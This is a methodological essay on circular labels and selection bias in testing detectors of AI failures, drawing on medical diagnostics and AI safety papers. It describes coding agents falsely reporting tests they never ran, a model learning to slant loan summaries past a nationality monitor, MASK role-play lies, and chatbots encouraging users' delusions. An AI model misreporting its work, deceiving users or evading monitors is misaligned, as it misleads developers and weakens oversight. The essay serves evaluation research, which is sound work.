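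The study shows that criteria can drift without any disagreement between annotators, because EvalGen works with the grades of a single user. It covered only nine people using one tool, so it cannot show how often criteria drift or how far. When criteria drift, early labels can go out of date. If a reviewer decides at the 60th transcript that partial test runs count as failures, the first 59 labels follow a different definition, and the team has to revisit them before using them to test anything.

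EvalGen is also circular, because it evaluates its checks on the same user grades that guided their selection. Its report card shows the checks' coverage, which is the share of bad outputs they catch, and their false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs they wrongly reject. The coverage is therefore an apparent recall, and it will tend to be too high for the same reason as the score of the best of 40 mediocre rules. Users who grade first have to grade only five outputs before they move on to the criteria, so both rates can be based on very few grades.

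### Learning or overfitting

Criteria drift may mean that the reviewers learned something about the failure that they could not have known beforehand, or that they fitted the definition to the peculiarities of the outputs they reviewed.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked domain experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for judging a model's answers, and had five language models do the same. All of them wrote criteria for three scenarios, first from the prompt alone and then after reading the model's output. The criteria changed between the two stages, as in the EvalGen study. They also became more alike, because after reading the output all the groups wrote criteria about features explicitly present in it.

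Some of this was surely learning. Experts added criteria in response to errors in the output and lay users in response to gaps, but the language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could reinforce errors and lead to "overfitting to flawed responses".

Their warning is about language models, but the convergence is some reason for concern about people too. If an expert and a lay user write similar criteria after reading the same answer, the similarity may come from the answer. Likewise, when two annotators revise a codebook over the same 50 transcripts, their growing agreement is weaker evidence than if each had worked from different transcripts. The experts in the study also wrote many of their criteria after seeing only the prompt. A safety team could similarly write down what would count as a false test report before reading the complaints, then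 record every later change and the transcript that prompted it.

With such a record, the team can test its revisions. For example, it might widen "reports tests it never ran" to cover an agent that says it has "verified the change", and add an exception for a log format that appeared in one founding case. The team then gives the old definition to one pair of new annotators and the revised one to another pair, and both pairs label the same fresh transcripts. If the second pair agrees no better than the first, the revision has probably improved agreement only among the people who wrote it.

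Better agreement would not be enough, since narrowing the category can also produce it. The team also needs a judgement that doesn't come from either definition, which it could get by asking developers who have read neither one whether each report would have misled them about the tests. A revision that brings the labels closer to the developers' answers on fresh transcripts reflects something learned about the failure.

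### Separating the people who write criteria from those who classify cases

Rheumatologists face a similar problem when they write criteria for diseases that no laboratory test can confirm. They usually validate a measure of how active a child's disease is by comparing it with an experienced doctor's opinion. Luca and Feldman (2013), in *Disease Activity Measures in Paediatric Rheumatic Diseases*, warn of "circularity of reasoning" in such comparisons. If the same clinicians write the criteria and classify the patients, the criteria will correlate strongly with the classification because both reflect the same people's idea of the disease.

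As a remedy, Luca and Feldman recommend that the clinicians who list the candidate items not be the ones who provide and classify the patients. They also recommend about 100 patients per group, drawn from a variety of practices, and a final test on an independent sample. If a panel chooses items by repeated voting, they say it should define consensus in advance so that it cannot stop at a convenient moment.

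Separating two groups of doctors will not help with anything that doctors in general overlook. In juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood joint disease, studies found that parents' or patients' overall ratings matched physicians' in only about 40% of cases. When children met a standard definition of inactive disease, only 65% of their parents gave a score of zero. The gap is partly because questionnaires often ask parents about general wellbeing, while doctors rate the disease. But pain and difficulty with daily activities also affected parents' scores, and a panel of doctors could agree perfectly while giving these too little weight. Similarly, the developer who received a coding agent's false report experienced the failure directly, and a safety team reading logs may not see it the same way.

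A recent project on scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs, put much of this advice into practice. Ross, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *Scleroderma clinical trials consortium classification criteria for systemic sclerosis heart involvement*, set out to define when the disease has directly affected a patient's heart. They divided the work as follows:

| Step | Who did it | Material or result |
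|---|---|---|
| Propose items | 11 rheumatologists, cardiologists and pathologists | 28 candidate signs and test results |
| Remove weak items | 12 cardiologists | Three items dropped, others merged |
| Weight the items | 21 rheumatology and cardiology experts | A number of points for each item |
| Set the cutoff | 28 doctors | 20 cases, leading to a cutoff of 11 points |
| Test the criteria | Consortium members who had not proposed or removed items | 168 other cases |

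Members submitted the 168 test cases before anyone had set a cutoff, so they could not choose patients who would fall clearly on one side of it. Each member rated how certain it was that the patient's heart disease came from scleroderma, and this rating served as the reference standard. The criteria had a recall of 78% and a specificity of 96%.

Ross and colleagues chose their cutoff with the aim of recall above 80% and specificity above 90%. On the new cases, recall fell slightly short. The insomnia criteria of Chu and colleagues narrowly met their targets, but apparently on the same patients used to choose the items. The result from Ross and colleagues is better evidence, despite the near miss, because it comes from separate cases.

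The project also handled disagreement differently from a team that revises its codebook until everyone agrees. The 28 doctors rated the 20 cases without seeing one another's ratings, and their answers varied widely. Rather than ask them to discuss the cases until they agreed, the researchers counted a case as positive if more than half considered it highly likely or definite, which was true of seven cases. A team that labels transcripts could also keep the split votes, which would show where its category is unclear.

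The separation was incomplete. Two of the researchers reviewed the ratings of the 168 cases for consistency, though before calculating any scores. The rule barred the submitting members only from proposing and removing items, so some of them may have helped weight the items or set the cutoff. When setting the cutoff, three specialists re-examined the cases that had scored close to it, so the criteria influenced which diagnoses got extra scrutiny. Everyone involved also belonged to the same professional circle and may have shared assumptions about the disease.

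A safety team of four could copy the main part of this arrangement. Two people would read the founding cases and write the codebook. The other two would collect new transcripts and label them without seeing it, using only a question such as "Did the agent mislead the developer about whether the code passed its tests?" Their labels would be less consistent than those of annotators trained on the codebook, and some of the detector's apparent misses would turn out to be disputes about the definition. But the team would at least discover these disputes, including the one over partial test runs that the two reviewers had settled by narrowing the category.

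## Correct answers that depend on the detector's own rule

If a test's labels come from the detector's own rule, from the same judge model, or from reviewers who have read the detector's verdicts, the test partly measures how well the detector agrees with itself. Colleagues who label new transcripts without seeing the codebook are free to disagree with the detector.

Doctors call it incorporation bias when the result of the test under study forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it, but the surgeons had looked at the same images before deciding. The researchers had no independent standard and acknowledged that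 their estimate of sensitivity might be too high.

Psychologists call a similar problem criterion contamination. The criterion is the outcome that a test is supposed to predict. Suppose a company gives applicants an aptitude test and later compares the scores with supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate high scorers more generously, and the test will seem to predict good work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) accordingly describes the usual validation study as one that obtains "an independent criterion measure".

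### A detector that helps to mark its own test

Suppose a team has 1,000 new transcripts, of which 100 contain real failures. The detector catches 50 of the failures and wrongly flags 50 harmless transcripts. A reviewer, working independently, finds 60% of the real failures and flags no harmless transcripts. To avoid missing failures, the team counts a transcript as a failure if either the detector or the reviewer flags it.

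All 100 of the detector's flags now count as correct. The reviewer adds 30 of the 50 failures the detector missed, which makes 130 labelled failures. The detector flagged 100 of them, so its measured recall is 77%. The table compares these results with the true figures and with what the team would have found using the reviewer's labels alone.

| | True value | Detector or reviewer | Reviewer alone |
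|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Specificity | 94% | 100% | 93% |

The perfect precision and specificity carry no information, because under this rule the detector cannot raise a false alarm. The recall is not much better. If F is the number of flags, M the number of real failures the detector missed and r the reviewer's recall, then

measured recall = F / (F + r × M)

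The formula does not account for how many flags were correct. A detector that flagged 100 transcripts at random would catch about 10 failures and miss 90, yet its measured recall would be 100/154, or 65%. A worse reviewer also raises measured recall. If the reviewer found only 20% of the missed failures, the original detector's measured recall would rise to 91%. With a perfect reviewer, it would still be 67%, because the 50 false alarms would still count as failures.

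The reviewer's labels alone give the correct recall, despite missing 40 failures, because the reviewer finds 60% of both the failures the detector caught and those it missed. Precision comes out too low, at 30%, because the reviewer overlooks 20 of the real failures among the flags. If the team knows that the reviewer finds 60% of failures and raises no false alarms, it can divide the 30% by 0.6 to recover the true 50%. An incomplete set of labels can therefore be more useful than a fuller one that includes the detector's own verdicts.

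### Reviewers who know the verdict and judges who share its errors

A detector's output can influence the labels even when the labelling rule excludes it. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias. After seeing a positive test result, the person reading the reference test may search harder for signs of disease. They cite a study comparing ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, in which there was no indication that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results.

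In the example, suppose the reviewer sees the flags and reads the flagged transcripts more carefully, finding 90% of the real failures there and 60% elsewhere. The labels then include 45 failures that the detector caught and 30 that it missed, so recall appears to be 60%. If the reviewer also accepts 10 of the 50 false flags, apparent recall rises to 65%. Hiding the detector's verdicts from the reviewer would prevent both errors with almost no extra work.

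Review would not help if the reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose the team replaces the reviewer with a judge model that also finds 60 of the 100 failures and raises no false alarms. If those 60 include all 50 that the detector caught, measured recall is 50/60, or 83%. If they include only 10 of the 50, measured recall is 10/60, or 17%. Neither the judge's accuracy nor the detector's differs between the two cases.

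Two prompts for the same language model will probably miss many of the same transcripts, which pushes the result towards 83%. A judge from another developer might share fewer errors, but the team would need labels from another source to check this. Human annotators can also share errors with a detector, as Yang and colleagues acknowledged of their own annotations.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

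Asking an expert to settle disagreements between a detector and a reviewer resembles discrepant analysis (also called discrepancy analysis), which researchers have often used to evaluate tests for infections. Because a new test may find infections that the older one misses, they run both tests, apply a third to the samples on which the two disagree, and use its result to settle the disagreement. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles on testing without a perfect reference standard, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report that this procedure is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

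The bias arises because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecks the agreements. The new test can only gain.

The detector and the original reviewer disagree on 100 of the same 1,000 transcripts. Only the detector flagged 70 of these, of which 20 are real failures, and only the reviewer flagged the other 30, all of which are real failures. Which answers are recorded as correct for these 100 transcripts depends on who settles the disagreements.

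| Who settles the disagreements | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 30% |
| An expert who is always right | 63% | 50% |
| A coin toss | 81% | 65% |
| The detector's own model, repeating its verdict | 100% | 100% |

With a perfect expert, the precision estimate is corrected to its true value of 50%. The recall estimate, which was correct, becomes wrong because 20 failures that both the detector and the reviewer missed remain among the agreements. Settling disagreements by coin toss, without using the transcripts, makes the detector look far better than the expert's decisions do, because half of the disagreements are settled in the detector's favor.

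Some researchers also send a sample of the agreements to the third test. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether this removes enough of the bias. In the example, it would at least give the expert a chance to find the 20 shared misses, though they are scattered among 870 transcripts that both sides called harmless.

### Sobriety tests and infections in newborns

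American police use a procedure called a drug influence evaluation to decide whether drugs other than alcohol have impaired a driver. After a driver fails a field sobriety test and a breath test shows too little alcohol to explain the failure, a trained officer examines and questions the driver and names a category of drug. A laboratory may then test blood or urine for that category. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) appraised the three studies that American courts commonly hear as evidence that the procedure is accurate.

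None of the three measured anyone's driving or separately tested for physical or mental impairment. A laboratory result can show that a drug is in the body, but traces may remain for hours or days after its effects end. The evidence of impairment was the failed sobriety test, which was also part of the evaluation being studied. Kane concluded that the sobriety test served as both the test and the reference standard for impairment.

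In one of the studies, from 1986, officers judged that all 173 drivers in the sample had taken drugs. The laboratory found drugs in the blood of 162 of them, so the officers' precision was 94%. Because almost every driver in the sample had taken drugs, tossing a coin for each one would have given the same precision on average. According to the study's own report, there was no objective way to determine whether the suspects were too impaired to drive safely.

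Kane worked alone. The charge of incorporation bias fits the two field studies better than the third study, a laboratory experiment. In that experiment, the reference standard was the record of what each volunteer had been given, which the officers could not influence. But that record doesn't show whether the volunteer was impaired either.

Incorporation can also distort a comparison between two tests. Chiesa, Pacifico and colleagues (2015), in *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin as a test for sepsis in the first three days of life. Procalcitonin is a substance in the blood that rises with serious infection. Blood cultures miss some infections, so researchers often add clinical signs and other laboratory results to the reference standard. In 10 of the 18 studies, the reference standard included a test that the researchers were comparing with procalcitonin,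 such as C-reactive protein, an older marker of inflammation.

This gives the older marker an unfair advantage, since it helped to decide which babies counted as infected. The effect on procalcitonin is harder to predict. It may look worse by comparison, or better if both substances rise in the same babies for reasons other than infection. Chiesa and colleagues did not estimate the size of the bias, but they found that only two of the 18 studies reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. A safety team could make the same mistake by comparing a new detector with an old keyword filter on labels that the filter helped to produce.

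### The dispute over abusive head trauma

The most serious dispute of this kind concerns abusive head trauma, in which someone injures a young child's head by shaking or hitting. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a mistaken diagnosis can separate a family or send an innocent person to prison. No single test can confirm the diagnosis. Much of the argument is about three findings known as the triad: bleeding between the brain and its outer covering, bleeding in the retina, and signs of brain swelling or dysfunction. Both sides accept that abuse causes head injuries in infants, but they disagree about whether research has properly measured how well medical findings identify abuse.

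Brook, Rossant and colleagues (2025), in *A critical review of the American Academy of Pediatrics technical report*, argue that research on the signs of child abuse is circular. They identified 149 original studies among the 683 references in the academy's 2025 report and examined how children in each had been classified as abused. In 107 of them, the classification relied at least partly on experts or a multidisciplinary team. They object that such experts use certain findings as signs of abuse when classifying children, so a study of those children will report that the findings accompany abuse. The circularity can also be indirect. If doctors classify children by bleeding around the brain, anything that tends to occur with it, including retinal bleeding, will look like a sign of abuse.

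They judged that none of the 149 studies had dealt with this adequately. Thirty-two included confessions, but Brook and colleagues point out that nearly all known confessions came after doctors had found the suspicious signs, and that some people confess falsely. They would prefer accounts that independent witnesses gave before doctors suspected abuse. *Is external hydrocephalus a possible differential diagnosis when child abuse is suspected?* cites a study of 36 infants whose shaking had been witnessed, or was admitted when the child entered hospital. Only two showed the typical triad, and both had an existing vulnerability.

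Paediatric radiologists had answered a similar charge eight years earlier, after a Swedish government agency found only limited evidence linking the triad to shaking. In *Throwing the baby out with the bath water*, Saunders, Raissaki and colleagues (2017) reply that doctors do not diagnose abuse from the triad alone. They also consider injuries to the bones, spine and abdomen, earlier injuries to the child or siblings, interviews with caregivers and forensic evidence, and they rule out diseases and accidents. Many of the 28 papers that the Swedish reviewers had rejected included children with injuries at several sites, which would make any radiologist suspect abuse.

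Saunders and colleagues also think it is unreasonable to accept only witnessed or fully documented confessed cases, because these are very rare. They say a doctor who deliberately ignored relevant information would fall below the standard of care. They think a better study would compare the suspected cases with children who had some of the same findings but another diagnosis. They warn that shaking is repeated in more than half of reported cases, so unwarranted doubt can be catastrophic. In *Pouring out the dirty bathwater*, Lynøe, Rosén and colleagues (2017) defend the Swedish review as impartial and say they do not see how it has disrupted efforts to protect children.

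Professional bodies have taken the radiologists' side. Choudhary, Servaes and Slovis (2018), in *Consensus statement on abusive head trauma in infants and young children*, say that a multidisciplinary team makes the diagnosis using the child's history, examination, imaging and laboratory results. Nine international paediatric and radiology organisations supported the statement, according to Nemours' *Pediatric and Law Experts Define Abusive Head Trauma* (2018). When the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) published its report, the lead author said that "a wide breadth of evidence" supports the diagnosis.

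A doctor diagnosing one child should use all the evidence. This makes it hard for a researcher to measure how much one finding contributes, because the diagnosis already takes that finding into account. Other evidence reduces this circularity. If fractures and a witness would have settled a case without the eye examination, that case can fairly test the eye findings. It is hard to tell how many of the 149 studies contain such cases, because when a study reports only a team's opinion, readers can't know what the team relied on.

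The critics' result also does not show that the diagnoses are wrong. A circular study would report high accuracy whether the signs were good or poor, so it is not evidence for or against them. The cases the critics prefer may be unrepresentative, since shaking that someone films or admits at once could be less violent than other shaking. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Four of the six critics have testified in child abuse cases, three of them for both prosecution and defence, and a fifth leads an association that supports families who dispute such findings. Most of the 2017 respondents were radiologists whose own practice was under criticism.

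### Deception without agreed examples

Researchers who want to detect deception by AI systems have an even more basic problem with labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks the examples needed to test such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. An annotator who applies that label is making a claim about what the model believes and wants.

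On a practical view of belief, a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict what it will do. This works fairly well for animals, whose goals are mostly obvious, but less well for language models, because their goals are uncertain and their apparent beliefs change with the prompt. A chatbot that only talks also takes no other actions that an observer could compare with its words.

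Smith and colleagues describe three problems with existing test cases. One is that misleading behaviour need not be strategic. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit. To find out, researchers would need to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changed with what the monitor could be expected to detect.

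Role-play creates another ambiguity. The MASK benchmark, which measures whether models lie under pressure, includes a scenario where the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of posture and adrenaline. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model meant to deceive anyone, since an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Larger, newer models mostly rated the MASK prompts as unlikely to occur in real use. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

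A prompt may also change what the model believes, which is a problem because researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and label a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

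They then consider five ways around these problems.

| Approach | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known falsehoods instead of deception | Falsehoods are easier to produce | Researchers must still establish what the model believes and whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear | Deception without a stated plan gets the label "honest" |
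| Train a chosen belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they intended | They need the same uncertain methods to check that the training worked |
| Study agents in realistic tasks | An agent's actions may contradict its words | Each action has more possible explanations |
| Train on simple deception and hope the detector generalises | This has often worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without labelled cases of strategic deception |

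Labeling deception from a model's written reasoning comes closest to incorporation bias, because the annotators and the detector can rely on the same cue even if the detector never contributes to the labels. Suppose that a model deceives in 100 transcripts and states its plan in 60 of them. Annotators label those 60 as deceptive and the other 40 as honest. A detector that responds to phrases about misleading the user flags 54 of the 60 and 4 of the 40. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 58%, and the 4 deceptive transcripts it flagged among the 40 count as false alarms.

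In 2025 this mattered less than it might later, because the most sophisticated deception that Smith and colleagues knew of still depended on written reasoning. They note that this observation has the same weakness, since researchers may be unable to recognise deception that a model does not write down. They argue that a developer who wants to pause a deployment because of a detector's warning needs evidence that the detector works, and that these approaches do not yet provide it. They do not claim that detectors trained on simple cases will fail.

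### How a measure can outgrow its first criterion

A detector can be better than the labels used to test it, as Cronbach and Meehl explain with the example of the thermometer. People first had the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others, and the first evidence for the thermometer was that its readings roughly agreed with touch. Nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Different observers read the same value from it, samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises with the reading in almost a straight line. Eventually a theory of molecular motion explained why mercury expands with heat, and touch came to be treated as minor, unreliable evidence of temperature.

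They describe this as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way". Their other example is the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for what else was affecting the schoolwork or the teachers' opinions.

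A detector can legitimately overrule its annotators when evidence independent of the original criterion supports its answers. Melting points, for example, are regular whether or not anyone judges temperature by touch. The developers' preference for the detector's answers is not enough to show that it has become more accurate than its annotators.

For the category "reports tests it never ran", a team could make several predictions before looking at the data. Code changes that come with flagged reports should break more often once other developers use them. Flags should become rarer if the agent must attach a test log to every report. They should be about as common in one programming language as in another, unless there is a reason to expect agents to misreport more in some languages. Cronbach and Meehl give equal weight to predictions that two things are unrelated. In their example, a supposed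 test of anxiety gains support from its correlation with other signs of anxiety. It also gains support from its lack of correlation with social class and career aims, because this makes it less likely that the test measures academic ambition instead.

This takes much longer than calculating recall. It also supports a somewhat different conclusion, that the detector tracks something real and that the category's name describes it reasonably well. A team still needs labels or a statistical substitute to estimate what share of failures the detector catches.

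### Panels, composites and latent classes

A panel of experts is the most familiar substitute. The experts judge each case without seeing the detector's output, and their majority or agreed answer becomes the reference standard. This assumes that the panel is usually right and that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Blinding makes the second assumption more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it.

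Bilika, Nijs and colleagues used written case descriptions to test criteria for nociplastic pain, a kind of pain that injury to tissue or nerves does not adequately explain. Experts had classified the cases before anyone published the criteria, so they could not have seen the criteria's verdicts. But the experts and the criteria drew on the same ideas, such as widespread pain and unusual sensitivity. In *Reply to Schouten et al* (2026), Bilika and colleagues accept that this overlap may have inflated the agreement between the experts and the criteria, and that "criterion validity" may have been too strong a term for what they measured. Safety researchers who have read the same papers on deception may similarly agree with a detector built from those papers.

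A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that leaving the test under study out of this combination avoids incorporation bias. For example, a team might count a report as false if either the developer who received it or an annotator who reads the command log says it is false. If each independently finds 60% of failures, together they find 84%.

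The components' false alarms also add up. Suppose each component wrongly flags 2% of the 900 harmless transcripts in the earlier example. The composite then contains about 84 real failures and 36 false ones. The detector flags 42 of the real failures and two of the false ones, so its measured recall is 44/120, or 37%, while its true recall is still 50%. For a rare failure, the composite needs components that almost never raise false alarms and don't share the detector's errors.

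Latent class models need no reference standard. They treat the true status of each transcript as unknown and infer it from how several raters, including the detector, agree with one another. With three raters that each answer yes or no, there are seven unknowns: the share of real failures, and the recall and specificity of each rater. The eight possible combinations of answers give seven independent frequencies, just enough to solve for the seven unknowns.

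The basic model assumes that the raters' errors are independent among cases with the same true status. Three raters don't provide enough information to check this assumption. Suppose that the raters are the detector, a second copy of it that always gives the same answer, and the human reviewer from the earlier example. The model will fit the data perfectly by treating both copies as always right. It will estimate their recall at 100% instead of the true 50%, and the reviewer's at 30% instead of the true 60%.

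Using two prompts for one model can be almost the same as entering one detector twice. Statisticians have developed versions of the method that allow for related errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which different versions fitted the data well but produced different estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so a good fit doesn't show which estimate is right. The choice of raters matters more than the choice of version. For false test reports, a program that searches the computer's process records for a test run would be a better third rater than another language model reading the same transcript, because the program isn't affected by how the agent words its report.

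## Test cases selected by the category or the detector

Even when its labels are correct, a test can give misleading results because of which cases it includes. A detector's recall is an average over the failures in the test, and some failures are much easier to catch than others. Spectrum bias is the error that results when test cases are more typical or clear-cut than the cases the detector will be used on.

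In the invented team's sample of 400 new transcripts, suppose that 16 of the 40 real failures were blatant. In these, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test command. The detector caught 15 of the blatant failures but only 11 of the other 24, where the agent's wording was vaguer. Suppose also that 60 of the 360 harmless transcripts looked suspicious, perhaps because the tests ran from a script with an unusual name. The detector wrongly flagged 15 of these and 3 of the other 300.

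The detector's results then depend heavily on which transcripts the team uses. The precision figures below assume that one transcript in ten contains a failure.

| Test cases | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 transcripts | 65% | 95% | 59% |
| Blatant failures and plainly harmless transcripts | 94% | 99% | 91% |
| Vague failures and suspicious-looking harmless transcripts | 46% | 75% | 17% |

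Keeping test cases separate from development cases does not prevent this, since all 16 blatant failures were new to the detector. The category's name may be enough to cause it. An annotator looking for examples of "reports tests it never ran" will most easily recognise those that fit the words, and a team that needs harmless examples will probably pick ones that nobody could mistake for failures.

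### Known patients and healthy controls

Medical researchers often evaluate a diagnostic test with a case-control study, which compares patients already known to have a disease with a separate group of people who don't have it. They can instead test everyone who arrives with relevant symptoms, ideally one after another, and find out afterwards who was ill. Pavlou and colleagues warn that case-control studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. They cite Lijmer and colleagues' 1999 review of 184 diagnostic studies, in which case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold.

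The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines recall and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

The invented detector's diagnostic odds ratio is 1.86 × 19, or about 35. If the ratio tripled and both factors grew by the same proportion, recall would rise from 65% to 76% and specificity from 95% to 97%. If the ratio tripled but specificity stayed at 95%, recall would rise to 85%.

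The effect varies a great deal between tests. In one pool of 487 studies, only five compared severe cases with healthy controls. Their odds ratios were 4.9 times as high on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. A pool of 705 studies showed no statistically significant effect of case-control design. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* nevertheless found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect results. Across the sources of bias it examined, the effects were generally stronger for sensitivity (recall) than for specificity, so they are a greater concern for a team that mainly reports recall.

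Sometimes the choice of design seems to make little difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a rapid test for the disease, then removed four that had recruited people not suspected of having it. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, not materially different from the full set. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so five studies could easily miss a moderate effect of design.

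Research on blood tests for Lyme disease relies heavily on case-control studies. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* included 57 of them and only 18 cross-sectional studies, which sample patients and controls together. The reviewers rated all 57 as having a high risk of bias in patient sampling, because the design leaves out people who are difficult to diagnose. Researchers also often chose the cutoff for a positive result after finishing the study. The most common problem was incorporation bias.

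Researchers sometimes have little choice but to select test cases by category. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) used a case-control study to compare hearing tests for children starting school, because hearing loss at that age is so rare. In their abstract for *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, they note that experts advise against such studies except for the very first evaluation of a test. A safety team has the same difficulty with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, since a random sample of 400 would probably contain none.

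A case-control test also can't show how likely a flagged transcript is to be a real failure. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that researchers who draw cases and controls from a population of unknown size cannot calculate the probability of disease after a positive result. On a test set of 50 typical failures and 50 typical harmless transcripts, the invented detector's precision would be about 93%, compared with 59% in the archive.

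Selection can also make a detector look worse than it is. Doctors may order a test only for puzzling patients, and a safety team may fill its test set with transcripts that its reviewers disagreed about. Recall measured on those transcripts would underestimate the detector's recall on the whole archive.

### Nineteen chat logs and 28 codes

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how selection can enter careful work at several stages. It examines long, harmful chatbot conversations in which users developed or deepened false beliefs, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Some users believed they had awakened a sentient machine, and others that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

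The researchers obtained logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to parse, or did not appear to show delusions as the researchers' own codes defined them.

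A code here is a category that applies to a single message, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". Five researchers read the only three complete logs they had at that point, and samples from all the logs. They also drew on clinical questionnaires and descriptions of common delusions. They started with 53 codes and reduced them to 28, choosing partly by potential harm and partly by how common each code was in the logs.

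To apply the codes at scale, the researchers gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, a definition with positive and negative examples. The model read each message with the three before it and scored its match to the definition from 0 to 10. Over three rounds, the researchers labelled sample messages themselves and changed the codebook to resolve their disagreements with the model. Some of these changes probably clarified the definitions, but others may only have fitted them to what the model could recognise.

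This selection limits what readers can infer from the frequencies. Every log shows delusional thinking because the researchers excluded logs that didn't. The 28 codes are common in the logs partly because the researchers kept common ones. The counts do describe what happened to these 19 people, which fits Moore and colleagues' stated goal of being "descriptive—not to detect or classify delusional conversations in general". They also say that several codes capture behaviour that occurs in ordinary chats.

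Elsewhere in the paper, they are less cautious and suggest that companies or regulators could use the tool to flag conversations for concerning patterns. They add that doing this without many false positives remains a challenge, and they recommend using the present tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before human review.

### The 560 test messages

For each of the 28 codes, the researchers tested the model on ten messages that it had marked as matches and ten drawn at random, 560 in all. Three people rated each message without seeing the model's answer, and their majority view was the reference standard. Cohen's kappa between the model and the majority was 0.566, not far below the 0.613 among the raters.

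Moore and colleagues also report the two halves of the sample separately, and the difference is large:

| | Picked by the model | Drawn at random | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| True matches, by human majority | 166 | 25 | 191 |
| True matches the model found | 164 | 19 | 183 |
| Recall | 99% | 76% | 96% |
| Precision | 66% | 39% | 61% |

The combined recall of 96% doesn't apply to any real collection of messages, because most of the true matches in it were included only because the model had already found them. The 76% figure is much closer to what the model would achieve on the logs as a whole, but it is based on only 25 true matches, so its 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 89%. It also pools 28 codes, with an average of fewer than one randomly sampled match per code.

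The published recall is 100% for 21 of the codes, including the one for users expressing suicidal thoughts. For that code, people found eight true matches among the 20 test messages, and the model had flagged all eight. Those eight apparently all came from the ten messages that the model had picked. In the full logs, the model flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and two researchers who read all 81 confirmed 69. The logs are so large that ten random messages would almost never include a suicidal one that the model had missed, so the 100% is almost no evidence of how many it missed. Estimating that number would take a much larger sample of unflagged messages.

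The random half also suggests that the model applies the codes too freely. The model made 49 matches in those 280 messages, while the human majority made 25. Percentages based on the model's labels may therefore be too high, although the error will differ from code to code.

The researchers may have chosen some of the score cutoffs using these same 560 messages. Most codes required a score of at least 7, but the harm codes and four others required a 9. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that the original team selected cutoffs to maximise precision on a set of human-labelled messages. It gives the kappa of 0.566 in the same sentence, but does not state that these were the same 560 messages.

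The published counts support that reading. Of the 280 messages picked as matches, 30 scored below the final cutoffs, which suggests that the team raised some cutoffs after drawing the sample. The model's scores can vary from run to run, so rescoring the messages could also explain some of the 30. But that variation should affect many codes, and the model flagged fewer than ten of the 20 test messages for only four codes. Those four are also the only codes outside the harm category with a cutoff of 9.

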